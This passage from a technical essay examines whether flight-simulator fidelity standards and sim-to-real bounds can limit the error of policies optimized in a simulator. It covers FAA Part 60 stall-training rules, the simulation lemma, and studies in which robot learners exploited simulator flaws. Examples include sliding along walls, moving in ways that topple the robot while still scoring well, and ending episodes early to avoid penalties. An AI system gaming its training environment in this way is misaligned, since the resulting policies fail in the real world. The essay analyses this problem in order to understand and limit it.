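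The tests constrain the model more broadly than a list of maneuvers suggests. Several measure the airplane's natural oscillations, such as the Dutch roll, in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock. Engineers must match the timing of this motion over at least six cycles with the automatic damping switched off. The aerodynamic forces that determine this timing also affect many other movements, so a simulator that matches it is likely to get those right too. This is good evidence for small motions around ordinary flight, where the forces grow roughly in proportion to the disturbance, but poor evidence for a stall, where that relationship no longer holds.

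### When the training changed

An airplane stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep. The air stops flowing smoothly over the wings, lift falls, and the airplane may shake, roll or drop its nose. In 2010, Congress required airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and upsets. In 2011, the advisory committee described in the FAA's *Stick Pusher and Adverse Weather Event Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2010) reported that the simulators in use gave "an inadequate level of fidelity" for the training it recommended. The committee wanted the deficiencies fixed before any pilot trained beyond the first sign of a stall.

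The FAA largely agreed, writing in its *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), the rule that amended Part 60, that many existing simulators "may not adequately represent" the aircraft in the new tasks. Nearly all high-level simulators had already passed some kind of stall test, because the standards had included one since 1980. But that test mostly concerned the speed at which the stall occurred and covered little of how the airplane handled past the stall warning. A new list of maneuvers was enough to put approved simulators in doubt even though nothing inside them had changed, which supports the premise better than any single entry in the table of tests.

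Under the amendment, a simulator can be used for full stalls only if its model is valid to at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack at which the pilot should recognize the stall. The simulator manufacturer CAE asked the FAA to allow a lower figure where justified, since a pilot who recovers properly reduces the angle at once. The NTSB supported a wide range, citing the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, in which the angle went 13 degrees past the stall.

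The FAA defended the 10-degree figure by looking at how long a pilot would have to respond wrongly to exceed it. Some airplanes have a stick pusher, which pushes the control column forward when a stall is imminent or has begun. The Colgan pilot pulled against it repeatedly, and the angle of attack peaked only after some 30 seconds of wrong responses. In a 2004 accident, in which the pilots also resisted the pusher, the angle stayed within the proposed range for about 11 seconds after the pusher first operated. The FAA reasoned that 10 degrees was enough because an instructor should not normally let an exercise run much past the trainee's first mistake of this kind.

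This is a sensible way to set a limit for people because the trainee wants to recover and an instructor will stop the exercise. A learner that gained reward by staying stalled would not try to recover, and with no instructor to stop it, its episode would last as long as the program allowed.

### Models that are good enough for the lesson

Up to the stall, the simulator's pitch and angle of attack must match the flight data within 2 degrees. Past the stall, the FAA applies no numerical tolerances, but the simulator must show the correct trend through the recovery, and the model's supplier must document the data and methods used. Where a flight test would be too dangerous, the data for comparison may come from an engineering simulator, which the aircraft manufacturer uses to develop the airplane. Comparing a training simulator with an engineering simulator can reveal mistakes in copying the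 model, but not errors that both share.

The FAA gave up exact tolerances because manufacturers can't safely collect much data in a deep stall and because the airplane doesn't behave the same way each time. Small differences in the starting conditions, or in the wear on a particular airplane, can change which way it rolls. The agency therefore proposed requiring only a "type representative" model past the stall. Several commenters asked what that meant, and the final rule instead uses "exemplar," which it defines as close enough to the type of airplane for pilots to meet the training objectives.

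The main objective is for pilots to reduce the angle of attack before they correct a roll. For that purpose, the FAA explained, the simulator should roll if the airplane tends to, but it doesn't matter whether the airplane typically rolls 10 degrees left or 20 degrees right. A learner rewarded for losing as little height as possible might pick up this detail that the FAA considers unimportant. If the simulated airplane usually rolled left, the learner could start turning the wheel to the right before the roll began, which would worsen the roll in an airplane that rolled right. The rule requires modelers to include apparent randomness where the real airplane shows it, which would make this trick less effective, but a learner could still adapt to whatever pattern of randomness the modelers chose.

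The FAA relies heavily on a pilot's judgment in place of numbers. An expert who has stalled an airplane of the same type must fly the simulator, or an engineering simulator with the same model, and confirm that the stall is realistic enough for the training. If an operator can't find such a pilot, it may propose another method. For older simulators, the agency also dropped its proposed numerical tests of stalls in cruise and in turns and left those conditions to the expert, because flight data may not exist.

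Dassault, the French aircraft manufacturer, objected that extending a model beyond the available flight data could make it behave very differently from the real airplane. When another company raised a similar concern, the FAA replied that engineers already use judgment and analysis throughout a simulator, and that pilots already train in conditions that differ from the tested ones. It wrote that this practice had proven satisfactory because the models follow known physics. A study in the agency's Boeing 737 simulator also found that models built by analysis and carefully checked by an expert pilot could be effective for stall training. The FAA's reply and the study are persuasive about pilot training, which the agency was regulating, but they don't show whether a search could find something in those models worth exploiting.

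### Where the data run out

Part 60 divides the validation envelope for upset training into three regions, according to the evidence behind the aerodynamic model:

| Region | Basis of the model | Confidence that the simulator responds like the airplane |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-test validated | Recordings from the real airplane | High |
| Wind tunnel or analytical | Wind-tunnel tests or other reliable predictions | Moderate |
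| Extrapolated | An extension beyond both kinds of data | Low |

The first region can extend beyond the official tests because manufacturers often fly more maneuvers than the rule requires and fit the model to those too. The eCFR describes the simulator's response in the extrapolated region as a "best guess". The modeler may continue the last trend in a straight line or hold the last known value.

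Holding the last value can be very inaccurate at large angles. Suppose the data for a wing end at an angle of attack of 25 degrees, where its lift coefficient (a measure of how much lift it produces at a given speed) is 1.2. A model that holds this value still gives 1.2 at 90 degrees, where the wing is flat against the oncoming air and a real wing produces almost no lift. No competent instructor would leave a trainee there long enough for the error to matter, but if the false lift increased a learner's reward, training would favor staying there.

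Under the rule, training should therefore stay in the regions of high and moderate confidence. A brief excursion into the extrapolated region may still be reasonably realistic, but the instructor should know that the simulator may differ from the airplane there.

Boeing and the airlines' trade association, Airlines for America, told the FAA that existing models appeared to be good enough for upset training. The FAA accepted that many might be, but found the claim unsupported because in most cases the suppliers of the aerodynamic data had never given simulator operators their validation envelopes. Before 2016, then, most operators and their instructors could not have known exactly where their simulators went beyond the validated data.

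### The instructor's display

A simulator for upset training must now show the instructor how realistic the simulation is expected to be at each moment, for example as a moving point on a chart of the validation envelope. It must also show the trainee's control movements and the airplane's operating limits, including its speed limits, airframe load limits and stall angle. The simulator has to record the controls and the airplane's state against those limits over time, so that the instructor can spot a pilot who recovered with movements that could have broken a real airplane.

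Operators must also explain to instructors how each automatic upset scenario works, including any controls it weakens or disables. American's instructors would have needed such an explanation before Flight 587.

The usual chart plots the angle of attack against the angle of sideslip, which is how far the airplane is flying sideways. It does not show how fast the pilot is moving the controls, so a policy that fluttered the rudder while keeping both angles small could stay inside the charted region for the whole flight. An instructor would presumably see the flutter on the separate record of control movements and stop it, but an automatic check of the two angles alone would not detect it.

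The FAA originally proposed that simulators record and replay upset exercises with sound and video. Delta suggested that the simulator instead freeze or signal a crash when the load on the airplane or the control movements exceeded a limit. UPS proposed a simple warning flag for leaving the envelope. The FAA dropped the audio and video requirement, partly because of objections to the cost and to filming crews. It kept the requirement to inform the instructor but let operators choose how, so they may use a freeze or a flag as part of their method but don't have to. Delta's version would have missed some departures from the tested region, because an airplane can leave it without exceeding the load or control limits.

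The standard thus relies on a person to notice that the simulation has become unreliable and decide what to do. An instructor who discovers an ordinary fault during a session must likewise write it in a log, and the operator normally has 30 days to repair a faulty component that the simulator needs for its approval. This works only for errors that an instructor recognizes. Nobody watches the display during a reinforcement learner's training run, although engineers could program the run to stop at the same boundary.

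### International standards and learning machines

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, publishes its own criteria in a manual, Doc 9625, and many countries base their rules on it. The manual's fourth edition added standards for stall and upset training while the FAA was still writing the 2016 amendment. The FAA then adopted much of ICAO's wording and found only minor differences on stalls. For example, the FAA kept an extra test of the shaking that precedes a stall because the shaking can change at high engine power, particularly in propeller airplanes.

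The two bodies also disagreed about the definition of a stall. ICAO's signs of a stall include a lack of control in pitch or roll, but the FAA pointed out that an airliner can't be certified in the United States unless the pilot can control it right up to the stall. Both bodies, though, set their levels of fidelity according to the tasks that pilots will practice. The FAA can also base its approval of a simulator on another country's evaluation if the United States has a suitable agreement with that country.

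Part 60, as it stood in July 2026, applies to simulators that flight crews use to meet requirements for training, testing or experience. A company that trains a flight-control program in a simulator doesn't need Part 60 approval for that use. If it chose an approved simulator anyway, it would have good evidence of how the simulator behaves in the listed tasks, but the approval would still be for pilots performing those tasks with an instructor watching.

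## Whether a fidelity test can limit the error of an optimized policy

Regulators approve a flight simulator when it matches the aircraft in a limited set of maneuvers. The argument's fifth premise is that these matches do not limit the simulator's error elsewhere, so they cannot guarantee an upper limit on the gap G for a policy the learner has not yet found. Much of this is a mathematical question, so we start with an imaginary test, far stricter than any regulator's, that compares the simulator with reality for every action in every state.

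### A simulator that is nearly right everywhere

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved the basic result, known as the simulation lemma. The form commonly used today, restated in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), needs two measures of error. One is the reward error, e_r, the largest difference between simulated and real reward for any state and action.

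The transition error, e_p, measures how much the simulator's next-state probabilities differ from the real ones. Each state and action has a total error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every possible next state. The transition error is the largest of these totals. Suppose a robot that takes a certain action in a certain state falls 0.5% of the time in reality but never in the simulator. The simulated probability is 0.005 too low for falling and 0.005 too high for staying upright, so the total for that state and action is 0.01.

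If every reward lies between 0 and R, and γ is the discount factor, then for every policy

size of G ≤ e_r ÷ (1 − γ) + γ × e_p × R ÷ (2 × (1 − γ)²)

The proof looks one step ahead. Let D be the largest possible gap from any starting state. In a single step, the reward can be wrong by e_r. The simulator can also send the policy to the wrong next state. The probability of this is at most e_p/2, because e_p counts each misplaced bit of probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it has turned up. The mistake can cost at most R ÷ (1 − γ), the highest return that any policy can earn. From the next state onward, the two returns can again differ by at most D. Everything after the first reward comes a step later, so it shrinks by the factor γ:

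D ≤ e_r + γ × (e_p ÷ 2) × R ÷ (1 − γ) + γ × D

Moving γ × D to the left side and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma. The factor 1 − γ is squared because a mistake can happen at any step and can affect every later step.

With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, no reward error and a transition error of 0.01, the highest possible return is 100 and the lemma's bound on the gap is 49.5. This simulator misplaces at most half a percent of the probability at any step, which is better than most engineers could hope for, but the bound is still about half the highest possible return.

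Using the simulator to choose a policy doubles the possible loss, because its score could be 49.5 points too low for the best policy and 49.5 points too high for the one it ranks first. The chosen policy could therefore fall short of the best by up to 99 points. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this bound for tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, in which the shortfall is at most H² × e_p. For 100 steps and the same transition error, the bound is 100 points out of a possible 100, so it guarantees nothing.

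These figures are too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr show. The usual proof lets another half a percent of the probability go wrong at every step, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. They instead keep track of the share of runs that have not yet gone wrong, which is at least (1 − e_p/2)ᵗ after t steps, or 61% after 100 steps in the example. With no reward error, their bound is

size of G ≤ R ÷ (1 − γ) − R ÷ (1 − γ × (1 − e_p/2))

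For the same numbers, this gives 33.1 instead of 49.5. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found an example that reaches it exactly. In a version of that example, a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright and nothing after it falls. The simulated robot never falls and earns 100 points. The real one has a 1 in 200 chance of falling at each step and earns 66.9 on average.

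A tester could easily miss this error. If they put the real robot in the right state and watched one step each time, they would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, and would then have to do the same for every other state and action. In the formula Kearns and Singh use, the number of tries each state needs also grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the tries in each by 16.

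### A simulator that is right on average

In practice, fidelity tests sample only some states. Suppose pilots spend one step in 1,000 in a state where the simulator's reward is 1 point too high, and the reward is exact everywhere else. Averaged over all their flying, the error is 0.001 points per step, which looks excellent. But a policy that reaches that state and stays there gets 1 point too many at every step.

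The number that connects the two is the coverage ratio. For each state and action, divide the share of the policy's time spent there by the share of the test data recorded there. The coverage ratio is the largest result. It gives a simple guarantee:

policy's average error ≤ coverage ratio × average error in the test data

In the example, a policy that never leaves the faulty state has a coverage ratio of 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000. Its average error is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 point per step, exactly the limit the guarantee gives. The next table shows other policies in the same simulator, again with a discount factor of 0.99.

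| Share of time in the faulty state | Coverage ratio | Average error per step | Gap in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, like the pilots | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |

The simulator and its test result are the same in every row. If the pilots had never entered the faulty state, the measured error would have been zero and the coverage ratio infinite, and the test would have put no limit on the gap. Dann and colleagues call their guarantee "void" in that case. But a high ratio does not prove that a policy is exploiting an error, because the policy may spend all its time in an untested state that the simulator models correctly.

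Average error can also mislead in milder ways. Dann and colleagues fitted two models of a swinging pendulum, starting from data that underrepresented the states where its behavior changes abruptly. The standard model had an average error of 0.055, but 0.178 in those states. The second model, fitted with a method that finds large errors and collects more data there, had a higher average error of 0.076, but only 0.081 in those states. A test of average accuracy would have favored the first model. In the four other systems they tried, the second method reduced both errors, so the two measures don't always conflict.

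In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson gives an exact formula for the gap when the simulator's rewards are correct. For each step the policy takes in the simulator, the formula measures how much more the policy would really earn from the state the simulator produces next than from the state that would have followed in reality. The discounted sum of these differences is G. Errors do not contribute to G if they are in states the policy never reaches or if they leave the policy equally well off.

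The formula uses the states that the policy visits in the simulator, as does the bound in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026). Engineers can therefore find out which states matter by running the finished policy in the simulator and recording the states it visits, without risking a robot. To measure the simulator's errors in those states, they still have to put the real machine into them, which may not be feasible for an aircraft.

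### Testing again after optimization

That list of states exists only after training. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined the consequences for engineers who record data from a real system, fit a model to the data and compute a good policy for the model. Their guarantee contains two coverage ratios. The first is for the policy the engineers want to match, such as an expert's, and they can keep it low by recording data in the states that experts visit. The second is for the policy computed from the model, and nobody can know it in advance.

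To be safe against every possible policy, the engineers would have to spread their data evenly over all states and actions. In Ross and Bagnell's helicopter task, the state has 21 dimensions and the controls have four. Dividing each of these 25 quantities into only ten ranges gives 10²⁵ combinations. With evenly spread data, a policy that stayed in a single combination would have a coverage ratio of 10²⁵.

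Ross and Bagnell expect something close to the worst case in practice. Where data are scarce, a model may be badly wrong in either direction. The optimizer avoids regions that the model makes look worse than they are, at most missing an opportunity, but favors regions that the model makes look better than they are. Optimization therefore tends to raise the coverage ratio where the model's errors are favorable.

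One remedy is to gather new data after each optimization. The engineers fit a model, use it to compute a policy and run that policy on the real system. Half of the new data comes from these runs and half from the original source, such as an expert's flying. They then refit the model to all the data so far, compute a new policy and repeat. If an overly favorable prediction leads a policy into some state, the next batch of data exposes the error.

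Under this procedure, the guarantee does not depend on the learned policy's coverage ratio. The best policy of the series performs nearly as well as any policy whose states the original source covers, provided that some model of the chosen type can fit all the data. If none can, the engineers will notice because the fit stays poor. When they collect data only once, the policy can fail even if the model fits its data very well.

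Ross and Bagnell tried both methods on a simulated helicopter, which stood in for the real one. One task was to hover, and the other was to circle a point with the helicopter's nose toward the center. They compared three sources of data, including an expert controller. In the hovering task, with and without a control delay, collecting data once worked well with only one of the three sources in each case. Collecting data again worked with all three and eventually beat the expert. Both methods used the same amount of data, so the improvement came from where they collected it.

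The choice of policy used to collect the new data also matters. Wagenmaker and colleagues constructed a case in which engineers run the simulator's best policy on the real system, with some random variation, and learn almost nothing about how to improve it. The number of real episodes they need roughly doubles with each additional step in the task, so a 30-step task would take on the order of a billion. If the simulator is accurate enough, it works much better to train policies in it that explore widely and use them to collect the real data. When a real robot arm had to push a puck, this approach solved the task in all six trials, while the policy taken directly from the simulator failed in all six.

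*Memphis* (2026), a simulator for an AI agent, follows similar reasoning. Its developers based it on a model's own real-world attempt at the task so that it would be accurate in the situations such a model reaches. They did not estimate the error at each step, so their bound has no numerical value. They also warn that an agent from another model family may rely more on details they had to make up. The same warning applies to a simulator built for pilots and then used to train a learner.

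### Whether the worst cases matter

All these bounds describe worst cases, and many policies trained in imperfect simulators perform far better than the bounds guarantee. The worst case is a poor guide for a policy chosen without looking at its simulated score, such as a standard procedure that pilots practice, because the simulator's errors would have to coincide with its path by chance. This reasoning doesn't apply to an optimized policy, because the optimizer's curse makes the search more likely to select policies that benefit from simulator errors.

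Dann and colleagues show how easily a search could be designed to approach the worst case. If the reward is the size of the simulator's error at each step, an ordinary reinforcement learner will look for policies that run into as much error as possible. Under a smoothness condition, the highest score such a learner can reach also limits the gap of every other policy. Normal training rewards the task as well as the errors, so it should usually end up somewhere between a typical policy and the worst one, but none of these theorems determines where.

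*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines the worst case by comparing how a simulator and reality rank policies. The simulator will put some pair of policies in the wrong order unless its ranking matches the real one exactly, or one of the two gives every policy the same score. This holds even among nearly optimal policies, because some small change to a policy will raise its simulated return and lower its real one. The result is weaker than the title suggests, since the theorem covers only systems with a finite number of states and actions, and the loss from such a mistake may be too small to notice.

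The paper's second result is more useful because it takes the size of the mistakes into account. It gives a safe horizon, the longest task for which the simulator and reality cannot strongly disagree. With rewards from 0 to 1 and half a percent of the probability misplaced at each step, the safe horizon is about 15 steps if the engineers can tolerate a disagreement of 1 point. Within it, the simulator never prefers one policy by more than a point when reality prefers the other by more than a point. For an effective horizon of 100 steps, as with a discount factor of 0.99, they would have to tolerate 33.1 points, the same number as in Lobel and Parr's bound. (A walking robot that makes 50 decisions per second uses up 15 steps in 0.3 seconds.)

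Bounds are tighter when only the final result counts. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a task ends with a single score between 0 and 1, and the error in the expected score is at most the number of steps times the probability the simulator misplaces at each step. With ten steps and 0.5% misplaced at each, the error is at most 0.05, so the better of two policies will also score higher in the simulator whenever their real scores differ by more than 0.1. With 100 steps, the bound rises to 0.5, and the correct ranking is guaranteed only if the real scores differ by more than 1, which is impossible on this scale.

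The reply that worst cases are rare can therefore be correct for short tasks, for large differences between policies, and for policies not optimized in the simulator. For long training runs that end in a choice between similar policies, defending that reply requires showing that the errors the search favors are small, which a bound on the average error cannot do.

### Whether physics is smooth enough

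A better objection, from engineers, is that the simulation lemma's measure of error suits a board game more than a machine. Suppose a simulator predicts a foot's position with certainty and is off by a thousandth of a millimeter. The simulated and real positions each have a probability of 1, but they are different positions, so the transition error is 2, the highest possible value. It would also be 2 if the simulator were off by a meter. Even Lobel and Parr's bound then allows a gap of 99 out of 100.

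A fairer measure is the distance between the predicted and the real next state. It leads to useful bounds if the system is smooth, meaning that nearby states lead to nearby states. Suppose that two states a small distance apart are never more than L times that distance apart one step later. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the number L and the error of a single step to limit the error after many steps. Each new error joins the old ones, and all of them grow or shrink by the factor L at every step. If the simulator is off by 1 millimeter per step, then after 100 steps the worst possible error is:

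| L | Largest error after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 centimeter |
| 1 | 10 centimeters |
| 1.05 | 2.6 meters |
| 1.1 | 138 meters |

When L is below 1, earlier errors fade, and the objection holds. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends smooth models for this reason, to control errors that could otherwise grow with the square of the number of steps. When L is above 1, small errors can grow very quickly, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns.

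An airplane in steady cruise is probably close to the favorable case, since its own stability damps most small disturbances, but a stalling one is not. Contact is worse because a foot that barely clears the ground and one that just touches it may have completely different speeds after the next step, so L is enormous. L also depends on the policy. A cautious walk that corrects every stumble can shrink errors, whereas a fast gait at the limit of balance may magnify them, and rewarding a learner for speed favors the fast gait.

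Dann and colleagues also prove a version of their guarantee for smooth systems. In this version, errors are measured by distance, but the coverage ratio still appears as a multiplier.

To limit a simulator's error in an untested state, engineers need to know how fast the error can grow with distance from a tested one. If the simulator's pitch prediction is off by 0.1 degrees at a tested angle of attack, and the error cannot grow by more than 0.02 degrees for each further degree of angle, then the error 5 degrees away is at most 0.2 degrees. The figure of 0.02 has to come from knowledge of aerodynamics, because adding test points narrows the gaps between them but cannot rule out a sudden jump in error within a gap.

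### Keeping the policy where the tests were

If the problem is errors outside the tested states, engineers could forbid the policy to go there. Kearns and Singh's 2002 algorithm uses this idea. It counts a state as known once the learner has tried every action there often enough to estimate the results accurately. It then plans in a reduced model that contains only the known states, plus an extra state that gives zero reward forever. Any step out of the known states leads to this extra state. The real system gives at least as much reward after such a step, so the return in the reduced model is a lower limit on the real return, apart from a small estimation error. A policy therefore cannot gain from an error in an unknown state when it is planned in this model.

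The reply works if three conditions hold. First, the simulator must be accurate inside the known states, including in its predictions of how often the policy will leave them. Second, the boundary must account for everything the errors depend on, including the speed of control movements, which the usual chart of a validation envelope leaves out. Third, the simulator must score leaving as at least as bad as anything that could really happen outside. For instance, if the learner loses a point at every step inside the boundary and leaving puts it in a state that scores zero forever, it will rush to the boundary.

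Confining a policy to the known states may rule out the best behavior. Kearns and Singh prove that either some policy that stays within those states is nearly optimal, or some policy has a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown state. In the second case, the algorithm goes there and collects data until the state is known. This is fine for a program learning a board game, but in an airplane it would mean testing an unproven policy in flight.

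Tangri and Calliess avoid such flights by using real data from a policy already known to be safe. Their test estimates the safety cost of a new policy from the simulator, before it acts in the real system, using recorded runs of the old policy. A run gets more weight if the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to choose the same actions. For example, if the old policy chose an action 50% of the time and the new one would choose it 60% of the time, that step multiplies the run's weight by 1.2. The new policy can be deployed only if a cautious estimate of its safety cost is below a set limit.

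This guarantee holds however bad the simulator is. A poor simulator only means that more policies fail the test or need more real data to pass. In three simulated tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained policies in deliberately optimistic simulators and allowed at most a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy. Their method stayed within that limit and earned more reward than the other safe methods they tried.

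However, the new policy has to stay close to the old one. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each action in a 20-step run, that run gets a weight of about 38, so a few unusual runs can dominate the estimate. If the new policy takes actions that the old one never takes, the recorded runs contain no information about them. Tangri and Calliess also assume that the real system doesn't change over time and that each run starts afresh, and they identify the amount of real data as the method's main limitation.

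## How well measured fidelity predicts performance in the real world

Theorems about fidelity tests show only how large the gap G could be. To find out how large it usually is, researchers have to run the same policies in a simulator and on a real machine, or at least on a trusted stand-in for one. Some simulators predict real success rates almost perfectly, while others that seemed accurate produced policies that failed every time.

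### Nine navigation models in matched rooms

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested the indoor navigation simulator Habitat. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a room in three ways, scanned each arrangement in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. A small wheeled robot had to reach a given point using a camera and a position sensor. It could turn 30 degrees, roll forward 25 centimeters or stop, and it succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimeters of the goal.

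Nine navigation models together made 405 runs in a real room and 405 in a simulated copy of it. All nine had been trained by reinforcement learning in the Habitat simulator, with camera images and simulator settings that varied between models. The real runs took about 40 hours.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 means there is no such relationship. The correlation for success rates was 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which also rewards short routes, had a correlation of 0.60 and put 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

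One reason was that learners exploited the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Sliding raised the route score further because the score measured each move as a straight line from start to finish. A robot that slid around a corner could record a path that went through the wall and was shorter than the shortest possible route. Many simulators and game engines let objects slide like this because it makes movement smooth for human players.

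### How much of the improvement came from removing sliding

Kadian and colleagues then rescored the nine models under 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and left only 5 pairs in the wrong order.

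The original settings and the best combination both had no random error and differed only in sliding, so for these nine models the whole improvement came from removing sliding. Real robots move imprecisely, so someone who judged the simulator by its realism would probably have switched the random error on. The researchers suspect that the simulated error did not match their robot's.

Their published scores also offer some evidence on whether the models had learned to exploit sliding. Three of the nine had trained with sliding on. When it was on in the test, these three scored an average of 0.16 higher in Habitat than on the real route, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 for the other six. That is consistent with exploitation, but three models are very few, and the other six had also trained with random movement errors, which may have made them more careful. Five of those six also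 scored higher with sliding on, although they had never trained with it, so some of the overestimate came from an error that helped nearly all the models.

The figure of 0.844 also calls for caution, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine models and did not check them on new ones. None of the nine had trained with exactly the winning combination of settings, and the researchers did not retrain any. The experiment therefore can't show what a learner would find in the repaired replica, though it does show that a single error can ruin the predictions of a carefully scanned one.

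### A learned simulator with no falls in its data

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026) tests more directly whether accurate predictions lead to good policies. In it, the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The network takes the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts its state a fiftieth of a second later as 45 numbers, such as body speed and joint angles. The network's developers had released a trained version and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking.

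Singh had no robot, so he built a physics model of one in MuJoCo to stand in for the real system. The developers' walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 test episodes in this model.

He then trained new networks on the released recording, and they accurately predicted the robot's motion in held-out episodes. Policies trained in three of these networks earned simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the released network. In the physics model, the three policies with higher simulated returns fell in every episode, while the policy trained in the released network fell in 10% of them.

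The returns are not quite comparable, because training in the released network includes an uncertainty penalty. That network makes five predictions at once, and the learner loses reward when they disagree, since disagreement is a sign that the learner has entered a situation the network had little training data on. The three rebuilt networks made only one prediction each, so they had no penalty. This difference does not affect the count of falls.

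Singh traced the failures largely to the recording, which contained steady trotting and no falls in 10,000 time steps. In the rebuilt simulators, at most 0.2% of episodes ended in a fall. Even when he gave them the true history up to a fifth of a second before a fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. A policy could therefore move in ways that would topple the robot and still collect reward.

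The failed policies did move in unfamiliar ways. Their simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' policy. The ratio was 1.9 for the policy trained in the released network. Accuracy on the recorded data puts almost no limit on errors so far from it, which is the problem the coverage ratio describes. But the search may not have caused all of the distance. Only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turns that the learner had to practice were close to any in the recording, so the task itself also pushed the policies into unfamiliar states.

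The uncertainty penalty alone did not solve the problem. When Singh rebuilt the simulator with five predictions and trained it on the same recording, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

Singh also generated 6 million time steps of new data with the physics model, including movements from the earlier policies and random motion. In a simulator trained on these data, the learner found a different exploit. Its episodes shrank from 228 steps to one, because the penalty for disagreement outweighed any reward for walking and the policy could avoid it by ending the episode at once. Singh blames this partly on his own mistakes in scaling the data badly and training the network too little. But it is also a real example of a learner heading straight for the boundary where the episode ends because staying inside is penalized more than leaving.

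### Better predictions and worse walking

In the last experiment, Singh fine-tuned the released network by briefly continuing its training on data from his physics model. He tested 18 fine-tuned copies by training two or three policies in each. A policy's walking score measured how closely the robot followed its commands, and every step after a fall counted as zero. Singh had introduced this score after an earlier measure ranked two simulators third and fourth out of nine even though their policies never moved. The developers' policy scored 0.94, and a robot that stood still scored 0.07. A copy failed if most of its policies scored below 0.15.

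All 18 copies predicted the physics model's behavior better than the released network did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Thirteen of them failed:

| Fine-tuning | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 updates | 4 | 1 |
| 20 or 80 updates | 8 | 8 |
| 80 updates, each a tenth of the usual size | 2 | 0 |
| 160 or 320 updates, each a tenth of the usual size | 4 | 4 |

An engineer who chose the three simulators with the lowest error eight steps ahead would have chosen three failures.

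Like error at eight steps, error at 100 steps was not a reliable guide to walking, even though the policies trained on runs of 100 steps. Its rank correlation with the walking scores was 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65. Only two of the 18 copies beat the released network at 100 steps. One of the networks trained on 6 million steps beat it at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but when the developers' policy walked inside that network, the simulated robot fell in 39% of episodes, compared with none inside the released network. Short tests can still mislead. When Singh removed 30% of the weights from other networks, they kept 90% of their advantage over predicting no change at one step, but only 39% at 100 steps.

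This last check, running a trusted policy inside the simulator, ranked the released network and its 18 copies most accurately. The rank correlation with the walking scores was 0.79 for how well the trusted policy followed its commands, and 0.84 for how little the network's five predictions disagreed while the policy walked. The policy reacts to the simulator's own predictions during such a run, which doesn't happen in a test that replays recorded commands.

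It is too early to rely on this check. It was a secondary result, and the main comparisons Singh specified in advance were inconclusive. All the copies came from one network, so the check may measure only how far each had drifted from a simulator that already suited the trusted policy. A trusted policy also moves sensibly, so a simulator could simulate it perfectly and still contain an error that only a search would find.

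The audit as a whole has similar limits. Nobody has repeated it, and it covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, using a physics model instead of hardware. Training was short, and even the policies from the released network later fell in more than a third of episodes. It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned copies failed because of exploitation. In most of those copies the five predictions disagreed more, so the penalty may have kept the policies from learning to walk. The audit is therefore evidence that policies can get worse while short-range accuracy improves, but it is weaker evidence about why this happens.

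### When a cruder simulator transfers better

Closer physics does not always produce better policies. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) found that a simulator with no physics produced better policies for a four-legged robot called Spot than simulators with a full model of its legs. The learner had to steer the robot through unfamiliar rooms to a goal up to 30 meters away. The simple simulator moved the robot once a second to wherever its commanded speed would take it, and left it in place if it would hit something. The detailed simulators calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second.

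In a real office lobby, policies trained in the simple simulator reached the goal in all 15 runs. Policies trained in the two detailed simulators reached it in 40% and about 67% of their runs, and they often moved very slowly or got stuck near obstacles.

Speed explains much of this, because policies trained in the simple simulator gained about ten times as much experience in less than half the time. But Truong and colleagues also found signs that policies had adapted to the details of one simulator. For a smaller robot, success fell from 49.8% to 22.3% when a policy trained in one detailed simulator was tested in the other. Differences between walking controllers also contributed. Spot's manufacturer does not publish its controller, so the detailed simulators used another one, and their policies learned to compensate for behavior that the real robot's controller did not have.

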